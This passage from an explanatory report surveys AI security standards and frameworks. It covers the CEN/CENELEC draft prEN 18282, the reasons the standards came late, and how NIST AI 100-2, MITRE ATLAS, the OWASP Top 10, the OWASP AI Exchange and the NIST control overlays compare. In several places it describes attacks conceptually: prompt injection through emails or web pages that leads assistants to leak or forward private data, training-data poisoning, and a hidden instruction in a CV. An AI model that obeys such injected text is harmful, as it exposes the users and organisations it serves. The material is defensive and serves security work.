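CEN and CENELEC's draft mainly prescribes a procedure. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) describes the circumstances in which the system will operate, identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, and decides which risks are relevant. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, evasion, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

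An assessor can check much of this, including whether the provider listed the threats, carried out adversarial tests and kept the results. Two headings in the testing clause address difficulties described above. One covers the points in a system's life that trigger testing, which matters because models change. The other covers assumptions about what the attacker knows. A system may withstand testers who see only its answers but fail against testers who have its parameters, so a test result means little unless the assessor knows what access the testers had.

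Adequacy is harder to define. The acceptance criteria for tests share one page with four other headings, which leaves little room for thresholds for every attack and type of system, unless the clauses on individual attacks include them. The draft also has no normative references, which are other documents that a user must apply to conform, so it has to include its own test methods or leave the choice to the provider. Threats to generative AI get about one page with no subdivisions, although they include prompt injection, where guidance on what counts as adequate would be especially useful.

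One of the draft's guiding principles is that techniques are still evolving and won't be equally mature for every system. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. Another principle is that protection against all possible attacks can't be guaranteed.

Allowing alternatives is sensible because it keeps the standard from forcing companies to use a defence that doesn't suit their system. But it also means assessors have to judge whether an alternative is adequate, instead of testing for a specific defence. For example, a small company might sell software for screening job applicants, built on another firm's model. It can't inspect the training data, so it has a recruiter read every CV instead of letting the software reject anyone. Two assessors could apply the draft correctly and still disagree about this safeguard.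 One might accept it, while the other might object that a recruiter who sees a low score from a poisoned model will read the CV less generously.

So the draft can make the evidence fairly objective, because every provider has to produce the same kinds of records and tests, but people will often still have to judge whether that evidence is good enough. This is common in security work, but it is less than readers might expect from the scope, and companies that hoped for a clear pass mark may be disappointed.

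### Was it right to wait?

The best reason to delay a standard is that an early one can lock in immature practice. Suppose a committee had required every chatbot in 2023 to have a filter for known suspicious phrases. Vendors would have sold the filters, auditors would have checked for them, and customers would have written them into contracts. Attackers would have evaded them by rewording their instructions, as David C's warning about such filters implies. Companies would still have had to pay for the filters until the committee revised the standard, which could take years. Meanwhile, customers would have taken the companies' certificates as evidence that the problem was under control.

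The record of failed defences makes this a serious argument. If defences often fail soon after publication, a committee that needs three or four years to finish a standard may well choose one that attackers have beaten by the time the standard appears. Drafters can try to avoid this by requiring a result, such as a maximum success rate for attacks, instead of a particular defence. But then they need a test for that result, which raises the same problem as the 300 attacks.

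Much of what a standard could have required was already well understood, because security teams had decades of experience with access control, logging and checks on software from suppliers. Vassilev and colleagues write that securing AI will require combining defences specific to machine learning with established practice for secure software. David C emphasises deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary controls outside the model that limit what the system can do.

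Requirements of this kind are testable. For example, a rule might say that an email assistant can't send a message outside the company without an employee's approval. An assessor can replace the model with a short program that asks to send forbidden messages, and see whether the mail system refuses, without having to trick the model into breaking the rule. The result is the same on every run, and it holds however an attacker might gain control of the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same approach to design, in which developers assume that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it.

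ISO/IEC 27001 and similar standards already dealt with access control and logging, but a short AI standard could still have warned teams where these controls were needed. For example, a team with good access controls that mistook prompt injection for SQL injection might give wide permissions to an assistant that reads email from strangers, because the assistant belongs to the company.

ETSI's standard includes the familiar controls. prEN 18282 omits them, which avoids duplication but leaves its drafters with the part of AI security with the least reliable tests. That may be one reason the draft has taken so long.

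Familiar security controls, such as restricting permissions and requiring approval, don't work for every AI system. A car's vision system has to read road signs, and restricting its permissions wouldn't stop an attacker from altering one. An assistant built to answer strangers' emails can't do its job if every reply needs approval. For systems like these, an early standard could have required little beyond testing and documentation.

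The history of SQL injection shows the harm in delaying security. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, and by David C's account it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and leaks. He fears the same will happen with generative AI, which companies are now building into most of their applications.

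That comparison only partly supports the critics of waiting, because SQL injection had a remedy that developers were slow to adopt, while prompt injection has none. An early standard couldn't have supplied a remedy, but it could have required companies to restrict a model's permissions, keep logs and check where their components came from. The committee could have added tests of the models themselves in later editions. It had good reason to leave model defences out of a first edition while they were immature, but not to put off publishing one.

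## Which institutional and commercial conditions added to the delay?

Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay. ISO/IEC opened its AI security project in September 2022, years after researchers began publishing attacks on machine learning. The European project formally began about sixteen months after the Commission asked for it. Five other conditions may have contributed, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

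### Separate committees for AI and security

ISO and IEC divide AI security between two subcommittees, SC 42 for artificial intelligence and SC 27 for information security. SC 42 first met in April 2018. Its early projects dealt with risk management, governance, ethics, big data and the robustness of neural networks, according to a committee history from the subcommittees' parent, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). Only the work on robustness came close to security.

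In October 2019 SC 42 set up a temporary group to work with SC 27, and it renewed the group five times up to April 2023. SC 42 started work on ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, in October 2020, but work on ISO/IEC 27090 didn't begin until almost three years after the group was set up. SC 27 also had no obvious place for AI. DIN's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27* lists its five working groups, which cover management systems, cryptography, evaluation, controls, and identity and privacy.

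These dates fit the idea that AI security was delayed because it wasn't clearly either committee's job, but they don't prove it. SC 27 may also have had good reason to wait, because security guidance is hard to write before experts agree on what to call the parts of an AI system, and SC 42 didn't publish its standard on AI concepts and terminology until 2022.

SC 42's later work is weaker evidence than it looks. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record eight new or proposed projects, on subjects such as human-machine teaming and the reliability of AI systems, but none about protecting AI from attack. SC 27 was already writing ISO/IEC 27090 by then, so a second security project would have duplicated it. SC 42 also extended the schedules of five existing projects at the same meeting, which shows that standards within a single committee's field run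 late too.

Europe offers a rough test of whether putting cybersecurity work inside an AI committee prevents delays. Its AI standards committee, JTC 21, has a cybersecurity working group, but the draft standard prEN 18282 still missed its deadlines. Dividing the work among groups within one committee also has drawbacks. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen Commission officials had reviewed all the draft AI Act standards in February 2025 and found problems with how they fitted together.

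The split probably explains part of ISO/IEC's late start. It explains much less of the four years that followed.

### Too few people to write the drafts

According to ETUC, Commission representatives told JTC 21's November 2025 meeting that the delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission has an interest in this explanation, since its own review of the cybersecurity draft led to a rewrite.

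But Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of the Commission, describes the same shortage of people in *Bias baked in* (2025), its investigation of JTC 21. National AI committees may list dozens of members or more than a hundred, but the report quotes an officer of one as saying that about twenty keep track of the work and at most five write the standards.

People new to standards work can't help immediately. One of the 50 AI standards experts interviewed for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. By that estimate, a machine learning specialist who joined when the Commission sent its request in May 2023 would have been ready around the end of 2024, a few months before the original deadline. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that just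 getting access to the documents took nine months.

Standards bodies generally don't pay the experts, who typically cover their own travel and hotels unless an employer does. Another of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Ashley Casovan writes in a column for the IAPP that the work also requires knowledge of both the subject and the standards process. AI security combines two specialities, machine learning and security.

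Probably few people have all of this knowledge, but these sources include no count, and the Commission was referring to technical expertise in general. Recruiting more experts can also slow a committee down. Roberts and Ziosi heard that people who joined late or attended irregularly reopened questions the others had nearly settled.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public profiles and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, while most of the European companies had one.

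The group argues that these numbers understate the influence of large companies. A multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has an office, which lets it have people in several delegations. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described a similar practice at ISO/IEC, where each country has one vote.

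The European Commission has given two different accounts of industry's share of the membership. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it accepted that industry had the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It put the membership at more than 200 and said civil society was better represented than in other product safety work. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a JTC 21 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey results are on a members-only platform, so outsiders can't check them.

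Both counts could be roughly right. Corporate Europe Observatory found a corporate majority by counting consultants together with company employees. Without the consultants, the corporate share is 38%. If the survey let some consultants describe themselves as independent, it could have found no industry majority even if the committee's members were the same. The membership may also have changed between the two counts.

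The European Commission argues that companies are the main users of these standards and have the expertise to write them. It rejects extending the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the standards' writers, because the rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The Ombudsman's letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with clarifying its efforts at inclusiveness, but treats public access to minutes and to the list of participants as unresolved.

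Complaints about corporate dominance mainly concern what the standards will contain. Corporate dominance is a less convincing explanation for why they came late, because company staff do much of the drafting. Without those staff, the shortage of drafting time would probably have been worse, at least at first.

### What suppliers gain and lose

Companies readily write the standards their products need to work together. Railway builders, for example, have to agree on a gauge so that trains can run from one line to another. Roberts and Ziosi point out that most AI standards are meant instead to reduce harm to other people, and that companies usually need some outside pressure before they adopt them.

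AI security failures often harm people other than those who would pay to prevent them. Suppose malicious instructions in an email make an AI assistant reveal a law firm's files. The model's supplier may lose some reputation, but the firm and its clients suffer most of the damage. The supplier would have had to pay for the testing that might have prevented it.

Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from formal standards work. These companies had no tradition of taking part and little reason to learn the procedures, since their products work without the standards. Their absence would also have worsened the shortage of experts, because the companies employ many of the people who know the newest models best.

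Companies that do take part may prefer weak standards. An anonymous member of both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements cost industry a lot of money, and that lobbying had often kept ISO/IEC standards to recommendations. That could have delayed European standards indirectly. European bodies often save time by adopting international texts, and about 35% of CEN's standards are direct adoptions of ISO's. But a text of recommendations can't support a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, so JTC 21 has to write its own requirements.

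ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so it couldn't have served as the AI Act's cybersecurity standard. But there's no evidence that it became guidance because of lobbying. The anonymous expert was describing SC 42, and a different committee, SC 27, wrote ISO/IEC 27090.

A company may also hope that its own design becomes the standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies offer their internal policies as material for drafts, and that those that already have one can frame the discussion. This gives a company a reason to start early, which should speed up the first draft but leads to delay later if others refuse to accept it.

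Large US companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited, for quality management. Other experts objected that it concerns organisations, while the AI Act regulates products. The Commission eventually judged it unsuitable, partly because it covers risks to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year, and some of its interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay.

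Corporate Europe Observatory reports no such dispute over the cybersecurity standard, yet the quality management standard was finished first. A dispute between companies can delay a standard by a year, but it doesn't explain why security in particular was late.

### Why competitors founded CoSAI

Suppliers probably stood to gain from common security practice, since they set up an organisation to write it. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies launched the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in July 2024. CoSAI says developers were struggling with guidelines and standards that were often inconsistent and isolated from one another. CoSAI is an interested party explaining its own motives, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also described people as overwhelmed by the number of documents.

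One of CoSAI's projects extends SLSA, an existing scheme for recording how software was built, to AI models, so that a recipient can check who trained a model and whether anyone has tampered with it since. Such a record is useful only if the recipient's tools can read it, so competing suppliers have a shared reason to agree on a format.

CoSAI also suits suppliers in ways that a formal committee doesn't. Each sponsoring organisation has a vote on the board that approves official documents. Anyone may contribute, but academics, non-profits and governments have appointed seats only on the technical committee, which advises the board and has one representative on it. Sponsors can publish guidance without waiting for national bodies to vote or accepting requirements they dislike.

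Companies such as OpenAI were willing to cooperate on security, but they preferred a quicker forum that they controlled, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). The claim that suppliers avoided security standards is therefore only partly true. CoSAI may have taken some experts away from the formal committees, though it's equally possible that those experts would never have joined one.

### Weak demand from buyers

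A large retailer can require its suppliers to obtain a certificate, and they will usually comply because they don't want to lose its business. Roberts and Ziosi argue that AI suppliers rarely face a buyer like this. A few companies sell general models to customers in almost every industry, and few of those customers are important enough to dictate terms. Interviewees added that a certificate for a language model might lose its value soon after it is issued, because the model keeps changing.

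Suppliers lost little when a standard came late, because they faced no pressure from buyers or the law. Insurers could have applied some pressure by charging more to cover untested systems, but to set those prices they would have needed incident data, which the people drafting standards also lacked.

This explanation has two weaknesses. First, Roberts and Ziosi studied standards on fairness in language models. Buyers have more reason to care about security than about fairness, because a breach can hurt them directly. Second, their interviewees were explaining why few companies adopt existing AI standards. Low adoption might discourage companies from sending experts to write the next standard, but that is an inference.

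The AI Act created strong demand for prEN 18282, but the standard was still late. Companies under legal pressure may send people to work on a standard, but they can't train those people in a few months.

The Commission's proposal to tie the high-risk duties to the availability of standards may have rewarded delay for a time, because any company that wanted more time had a reason to raise another objection in committee. The fixed dates in the final amendment removed most of that incentive. There is no evidence that anyone acted on it, and the cybersecurity draft was already late before the proposal. Demand for standards has since also grown through contracts and certificates.

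### Changes in US policy

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST a large programme on AI safety and security, including guidelines for testing models. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do part of this work. Despite the added work, Congress cut NIST's overall budget for 2024.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. NIST lost staff that year through dismissals and resignations as the administration shrank the federal workforce. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In her IAPP column, Casovan contrasts the renaming with efforts to scale back AI regulation and mentions it alongside other countries' active work on standards. The centre kept security in its remit.

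NIST continued its security work through these changes. It published its updated taxonomy of attacks in March 2025, two months after the revocation, and later began drafting control overlays for AI systems. Overall cuts to budget and staff don't measure how much time the people working on AI security lost.

The dates also make US policy an unlikely cause of the delays in formal standards. ISO/IEC 27090 had been under way for 28 months when Trump revoked the order, and it went to ballot three months later. NIST has no formal role in JTC 21's votes, but it could have helped the committees through its "zero drafts", early texts it prepares with outside contributors to speed up standards work. Staff cuts may therefore have left the committees with less help. The effect on NIST's own guidance was probably larger.

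### Ranking the causes

The ranking below is a judgement about the formal standards, and the evidence is too thin to say how many months each cause added.

| Rank | Cause | Reason for the rank | Claims that rest only on interested parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shortage of experts | The Commission and its critics both describe it, and it affects every stage of drafting | That it caused most of the European delay, as Commission representatives said according to ETUC |
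| 2 | Separate committees | Public records show a gap of almost three years before ISO/IEC 27090 began, but Europe was late without this split | None |
| 3 | Weak demand | Independent interviews support it, but they concern fairness and adoption | None |
| 4 | Suppliers' incentives | They explain some companies' absence, but CoSAI shows a willingness to cooperate | That companies delayed work deliberately, and that one dispute cost a year (Corporate Europe Observatory); why competitors founded CoSAI (CoSAI) |
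| 5 | US policy | The main changes came after most of the delay | None |

The order of the middle three causes is uncertain, partly because they overlap. If buyers had asked for evidence of security in 2020, suppliers would have had a reason to pay more experts to sit on committees, and the shortage of experts might have been less severe when the Commission's request arrived. That would put weak demand at the top. But nobody has shown that more demand would have produced the experts in time, whereas people on both sides of the argument about JTC 21 have reported the shortage.

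## What do the main reference frameworks contain?

By the end of 2023 security teams could already choose among several free frameworks, and more have appeared since. They often serve different purposes, which makes it hard to say which is best. For example, a manager can't use a catalogue of attacks to decide what to fix first, and an engineer can't learn how to configure a training server from a ranked list. ETSI's European Standard belongs in the comparison too, because teams can use it for reference even if they don't plan to claim conformity.

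### What can go wrong

NIST AI 100-2, the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, first divides systems into predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, as a spam filter does, and generative AI, which produces new text, pictures or other content. Within each type, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and the capabilities the attacker needs. The goals are to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output or extract private information. For generative AI, they also include getting past restrictions on misuse. The capabilities include control over training data and the ability to query the model.

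For example, the taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under generative AI. The attacker needs control over a resource that the model will read, such as a web page. The taxonomy divides the attack by goal, because the same technique can stall a system, make it give wrong answers or make it leak a user's data. A designer can see that these three problems have one source. If the model reads only documents that the company controls, outsiders lose the capability they need for all three.

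Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.033 for membership inference, so that other documents can refer to it exactly. The current edition dates from March 2025, and NIST's project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still cited it in October 2026. The taxonomy discusses countermeasures and their limits, but it doesn't rank the attacks or specify which controls a company should adopt.

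MITRE ATLAS covers an attack from beginning to end. It is modeled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of what intruders do in ordinary computer networks. Both are made up of tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting into a network or copying data out of it, and techniques, which are ways to achieve those goals. ATLAS takes most of its tactics from ATT&CK and adds some for AI, such as gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it. An analyst who already sorts incidents by ATT&CK's tactics can therefore start using ATLAS with little training.

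The ATLAS catalogue links its techniques to case studies. One case study for the technique "Poison Training Data" is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and users fed it offensive language until it repeated that language to other people. Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

Some of the case studies in ATLAS are exercises rather than real attacks. In one, researchers got past a commercial malware detector that used machine learning. So counting case studies is a poor way to estimate how common a technique is. ATLAS also doesn't rank techniques. It lists mitigations, but a team can't tell from the list how much of a mitigation is enough.

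### What matters most

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks ten risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). The third edition came out in early August 2026. Each entry explains a risk, describes possible attacks and suggests mitigations, according to its download page (OWASP, 2026).

Earlier editions relied on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners about which risks mattered most. For 2026, the project also compared the practitioners' vote with records of actual incidents. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, described the process to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to read and sort the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to use.

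The table shows each risk's new rank, as reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, next to its rank in the 2025 edition.

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal or confidential data |
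| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model can do more than its job requires |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software component from outside is unsafe |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with training data or with the model |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Heavy use runs up costs or exhausts capacity |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | People rely on false output |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Users get at instructions or other context meant to stay hidden |
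| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The store from which the application fetches text for the model has flaws |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

Excessive agency rose three places, and in this case the vote matched the incidents, according to CyberSaint's vendor guide *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. An application has this flaw if it gives a model unnecessary functions, overly broad permissions, or freedom to act without anyone's approval. Suppose an assistant only has to summarise email, but its mail plug-in can also send messages. An attacker's email could then make the assistant forward private correspondence. For such a case, OWASP advises using a plug-in that can only read mail, giving it read-only access to the mailbox, and having the user approve anything that goes out.

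The vote and the incident data disagreed on prompt injection, which kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP had good reason not to demote it, because attacks on a company's internal chatbot rarely reach a public database, and those that leak data may be recorded as disclosure. Still, the top position rests mostly on expert opinion, which readers of an "evidence-based" list might not expect.

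Misinformation moved the other way, rising two places because of the incident data, although practitioners had ranked it lower. Invicti, another security vendor, calls even the new position "probably still conservative" and thinks many teams judge the risk by how people used language models in the past. That may be right, but the choice of databases probably also raised the ranking, since a database of AI harms can include cases in which a chatbot made something up without any attacker's help. Those are reliability failures, so a security team that works down the list will be responsible for some problems outside its field.

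The ranking is a poor guide to the order of work. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, but it is one of the easier risks to address. If an application passes a model's output to a database, developers can use the same parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. Teams have little reason to wait for a solution to prompt injection before doing this.

The list doesn't cover predictive systems such as fraud detectors, and OWASP keeps a separate list for AI agents. One ranking can't suit every application, since disclosure is a smaller risk for a public chatbot with no access to private data than for a medical assistant. A supplier's claim to be "OWASP compliant" has no fixed meaning, because the list contains no requirements. OWASP has also expanded the links from the list to NIST's documents and ATLAS, which helps teams find more detail on an attack.

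### What to do about it

The OWASP AI Exchange covers threats and controls for all kinds of AI. It sorts threats by whether the attacker gets in through ordinary use of the model, the development process, or a conventional attack on the running system. Some controls address a particular threat, while others, such as those that limit the effects of unwanted behaviour, apply to nearly all threats. Least model privilege limits these effects by restricting the data a model can reach and the actions it can trigger. It helps whether the unwanted behaviour comes from an injected instruction, poisoned data or a simple mistake.

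Contributors to the Exchange revise it continuously, so it can cover a new attack within weeks. But a contract can't simply require a supplier to follow it, because the text may be different next month. It also has no pass marks, so readers learn what a control is for but have to decide for themselves how far to take it.

ETSI EN 304 223 has a fixed text, with requirements under 13 principles. It arranges the principles by the five phases of a system's life:

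- **Design:** make staff aware of threats, design for security as well as performance, assess threats and manage risks, and make human responsibility possible.
- **Development:** track and protect assets, secure the infrastructure, secure the supply chain, document data, models and prompts, and test.
- **Deployment:** inform users and other people the system affects.
- **Maintenance:** supply security updates, and monitor the system's behaviour.
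- **End of life:** dispose of data and models properly.

The last principle requires a developer or operator that takes a model out of service to securely delete the data and configuration details that go with it. An abandoned copy of a model can still reveal its training data. The standard assigns its duties to particular parties, mainly the developer and the system operator, so a hospital that buys diagnostic software can see which duties are its own. It sets no numerical thresholds, and it isn't meant for research systems that nobody will deploy.

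The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, first released in July 2025, is much longer. It contains 243 control objectives in 18 domains and builds on the alliance's older matrix for cloud services. One domain, on model security, is new. Its controls include scanning model artifacts, the files that make up a model, for vulnerabilities before anyone uses them.

Each control comes with notes on the threats it addresses, its life cycle stage and the company that should carry it out. The last note is probably the most useful, because a single product may depend on a cloud provider, a model supplier and an application developer, and each could assume that another has done the scanning.

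The matrix comes with a questionnaire, and suppliers can publish their answers through the alliance's STAR for AI programme. A higher level of the programme also requires a certificate for the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The objectives define what a supplier should achieve but don't specify how thorough testing must be, so a supplier that spent an afternoon on adversarial testing can give the same "yes" as one that spent three months.

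Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) began in June 2023 as six broad principles, such as extending existing security foundations to AI. The principles were uncontroversial but too general for an engineer to do much with. Google later added a more practical risk map, which shows where in a system each risk arises and which controls reduce it. The map also separates companies that create models from those that only use them. Data poisoning, for example, is mainly the creators' responsibility, because they can filter the training data and control who can change it.

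In 2025 Google donated the map's data to CoSAI. Google's competitors in the coalition can now correct and extend the map, which makes it more plausible as common ground than one company's guidance. The map still doesn't rank the risks or include requirements that an outsider could check.

### Building a control overlay

Many large organisations, especially US federal agencies, already choose their security measures from NIST's SP 800-53, a general catalogue of more than a thousand controls and extensions of controls. A control overlay adapts part of this catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* justifies overlays for AI on the grounds that AI systems run on ordinary IT infrastructure and these organisations already have procedures for planning controls and assessing whether they work. An overlay lets them protect AI systems without setting up a second set of procedures.

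NIST plans overlays for five use cases:

1. adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
2. using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
3. using a single AI agent;
4. using several agents that work together;
5. security controls for AI developers.

Only the second has worked examples so far, in an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued for a workshop. In one of the outline's two scenarios, a company uses software that scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and does the first round of screening. The company updates the model later, once it knows how the interviews and hires turned out. An overlay for such a system is built as follows.

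NIST assumes that the company already has a security programme and has put in place the "moderate baseline". This is a ready-made selection of controls from NIST's catalogue for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm.

The drafters look for catalogue controls that would counter the attacks in NIST AI 100-2. For attacks that extract information through a model's answers, they chose SC-07(10), which covers preventing the unauthorised removal of data (exfiltration).

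**Select.** The outline covers eleven controls. Five are in the moderate baseline, so the company should already have them and only needs to extend them to AI. The other six, including SC-07(10), are additions to that baseline.

**Adapt.** Many catalogue controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. RA-05, for example, requires vulnerability scanning but leaves the frequency open. The outline proposes scanning when the system goes into use, after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. Otherwise, a company that scans its servers every quarter would have no reason to scan again when it retrains the model.

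The **supplement** then explains what the control means for AI. AC-06 requires least privilege, which means everyone has only the access their work requires. The outline applies this rule to software as well as to the staff accounts companies tend to think of. It suggests giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity, with access only to the datasets and files it needs.

Almost all the AI-specific content so far is of this last kind. All eleven controls get extra explanation, one gets a proposed value for a blank, and none gets new wording for the requirement. This makes the overlay quick to adopt, because assessors already know the controls. But explanation is weaker than a requirement, so a company could meet AC-06 as written while ignoring the advice about pipelines. The balance between explanation and requirements may shift, since NIST lists another 48 candidates,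 ranging from voltage controls for power equipment to differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person.

At least one passage in the outline could mislead. For a control on detecting unauthorised commands, it recommends checking incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is reasonable for commands that an operating system or database might run, but it wouldn't catch the hidden line in David C's example of a doctored CV, because that line is ordinary prose. A company that builds its CV screener on a language model would also need the generative AI overlay. NIST intends the overlays to be used together, but it hasn't published the generative AI one.

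The overlays don't cover the basic security programme that an organisation needs before using them, so a small company without one can't start with them. They are also voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

### The overlays' timetable and their new name

NIST released a concept paper for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) on 14 August 2025. It first hoped to issue a public draft of one overlay early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. Instead, on 8 January 2026, it issued the annotated outline and a new plan to publish drafts of a methods volume and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project page, which NIST last updated on 20 October 2026, lists no draft later than the January outline, so voluntary guidance from a single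 agency can evidently run late too, even though it needs no international vote.

In the October update, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It did so because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order covers official communications and documents other than statutes, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

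The five use cases are the same under the new name, and "predictive SI" still includes software that sorts CVs, so the change doesn't mean that NIST has turned to more powerful systems. NIST left its earlier publications unaltered, so anyone looking for the guidance has to search under both names. The new abbreviation also clashes with SP 800-53, where "SI" already marks the System and Information Integrity family of controls. SI-04, for example, is the control for system monitoring, and it applies to any computer system.

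### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

The overlays are for people who configure systems. NIST is writing a second document, the Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596), for those who run a whole security programme. It applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

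*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, puts three columns beside each outcome. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI for defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. Only "Secure" is AI security in the strict sense. Each column has a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), and many also include some advice on AI.

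For example, outcome GV.OC-04 is that the organisation understands and communicates the services that outsiders expect from it. Under "Secure" it has priority 1, with advice to tell users what the AI system is for, how it makes decisions, when it makes mistakes and what to do then. Under "Thwart" it has priority 3, and the draft's only guidance is that standard cybersecurity practices apply. That statement recurs often and helps managers see which parts of an existing programme can stay as they are.

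Megas and colleagues say that setting priorities is subjective and based on observation and expert opinion, and that a priority of 3 doesn't mean an outcome is unimportant. The draft leaves particular tests and settings to the overlays and other references. It also doesn't define AI. They wanted the text to stay useful as the technology changes, but without a definition two departments can disagree about whether the draft covers an old rule-based system.

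The draft came out on 16 December 2025, and the comment period closed on 30 January 2026. NIST received more than 1,400 comments, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for one of three online meetings in April and May. Many commenters asked which duties belong to developers, to the companies that deploy AI and to end users. NIST favours naming the relevant roles beside each outcome, but worries that this could make the Profile too rigid for organisations that divide the work differently.

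Commenters disagreed about the "AI bill of materials", a list of the models, datasets and other components in a system. Some thought it necessary for audits, while others thought its standards and tools were too immature to mention. NIST leans towards a short list of minimum contents, to supplement the software bills of materials that companies already use. It also plans to publish the final version as a PDF and a spreadsheet, in which readers can filter out the columns they don't need.

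By November 2026 there was still no second draft. NIST's page for the project, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

The table sets the frameworks side by side.

| Framework | Question it answers | Latest version | Can conformity be assessed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | What kinds of attack exist? | March 2025 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | How do attacks proceed, step by step? | Online, updated regularly | No |
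| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Which risks matter most? | August 2026 | No |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Which controls answer which threats? | Online, updated continuously | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | What must developers and operators do in each phase? | December 2025 | Yes, against its "shall" requirements, but it isn't a certification scheme |
| AI Controls Matrix (Cloud Security Alliance) | Which controls apply, and who carries them out? | Version 1, first released July 2025 | Partly, through the STAR for AI programme |
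| SAIF, now with CoSAI | Where do risks arise in a system, and what reduces them? | Principles 2023; risk map donated 2025 | No |
| NIST control overlays (COSIS, formerly COSAiS) | How should existing SP 800-53 controls change for AI? | Annotated outline, January 2026 | Not yet; no overlay is complete |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Which parts of a security programme need attention because of AI? | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | No |

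## How does a shared framework bring separate teams to the same practice?

A company that buys an AI system and the supplier that builds it usually have separate security teams, and each team can choose its own framework. If they choose differently, somebody has to translate every finding and questionnaire answer from one framework to the other. The two teams face what game theorists call a coordination problem, because both would save work by using the same framework, but each would rather use the one its staff already know.

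### The buyer's and the supplier's choice

Suppose the buyer's staff know framework A and the supplier's staff know framework B. The table gives made-up payoffs for each combination, with the buyer's first.

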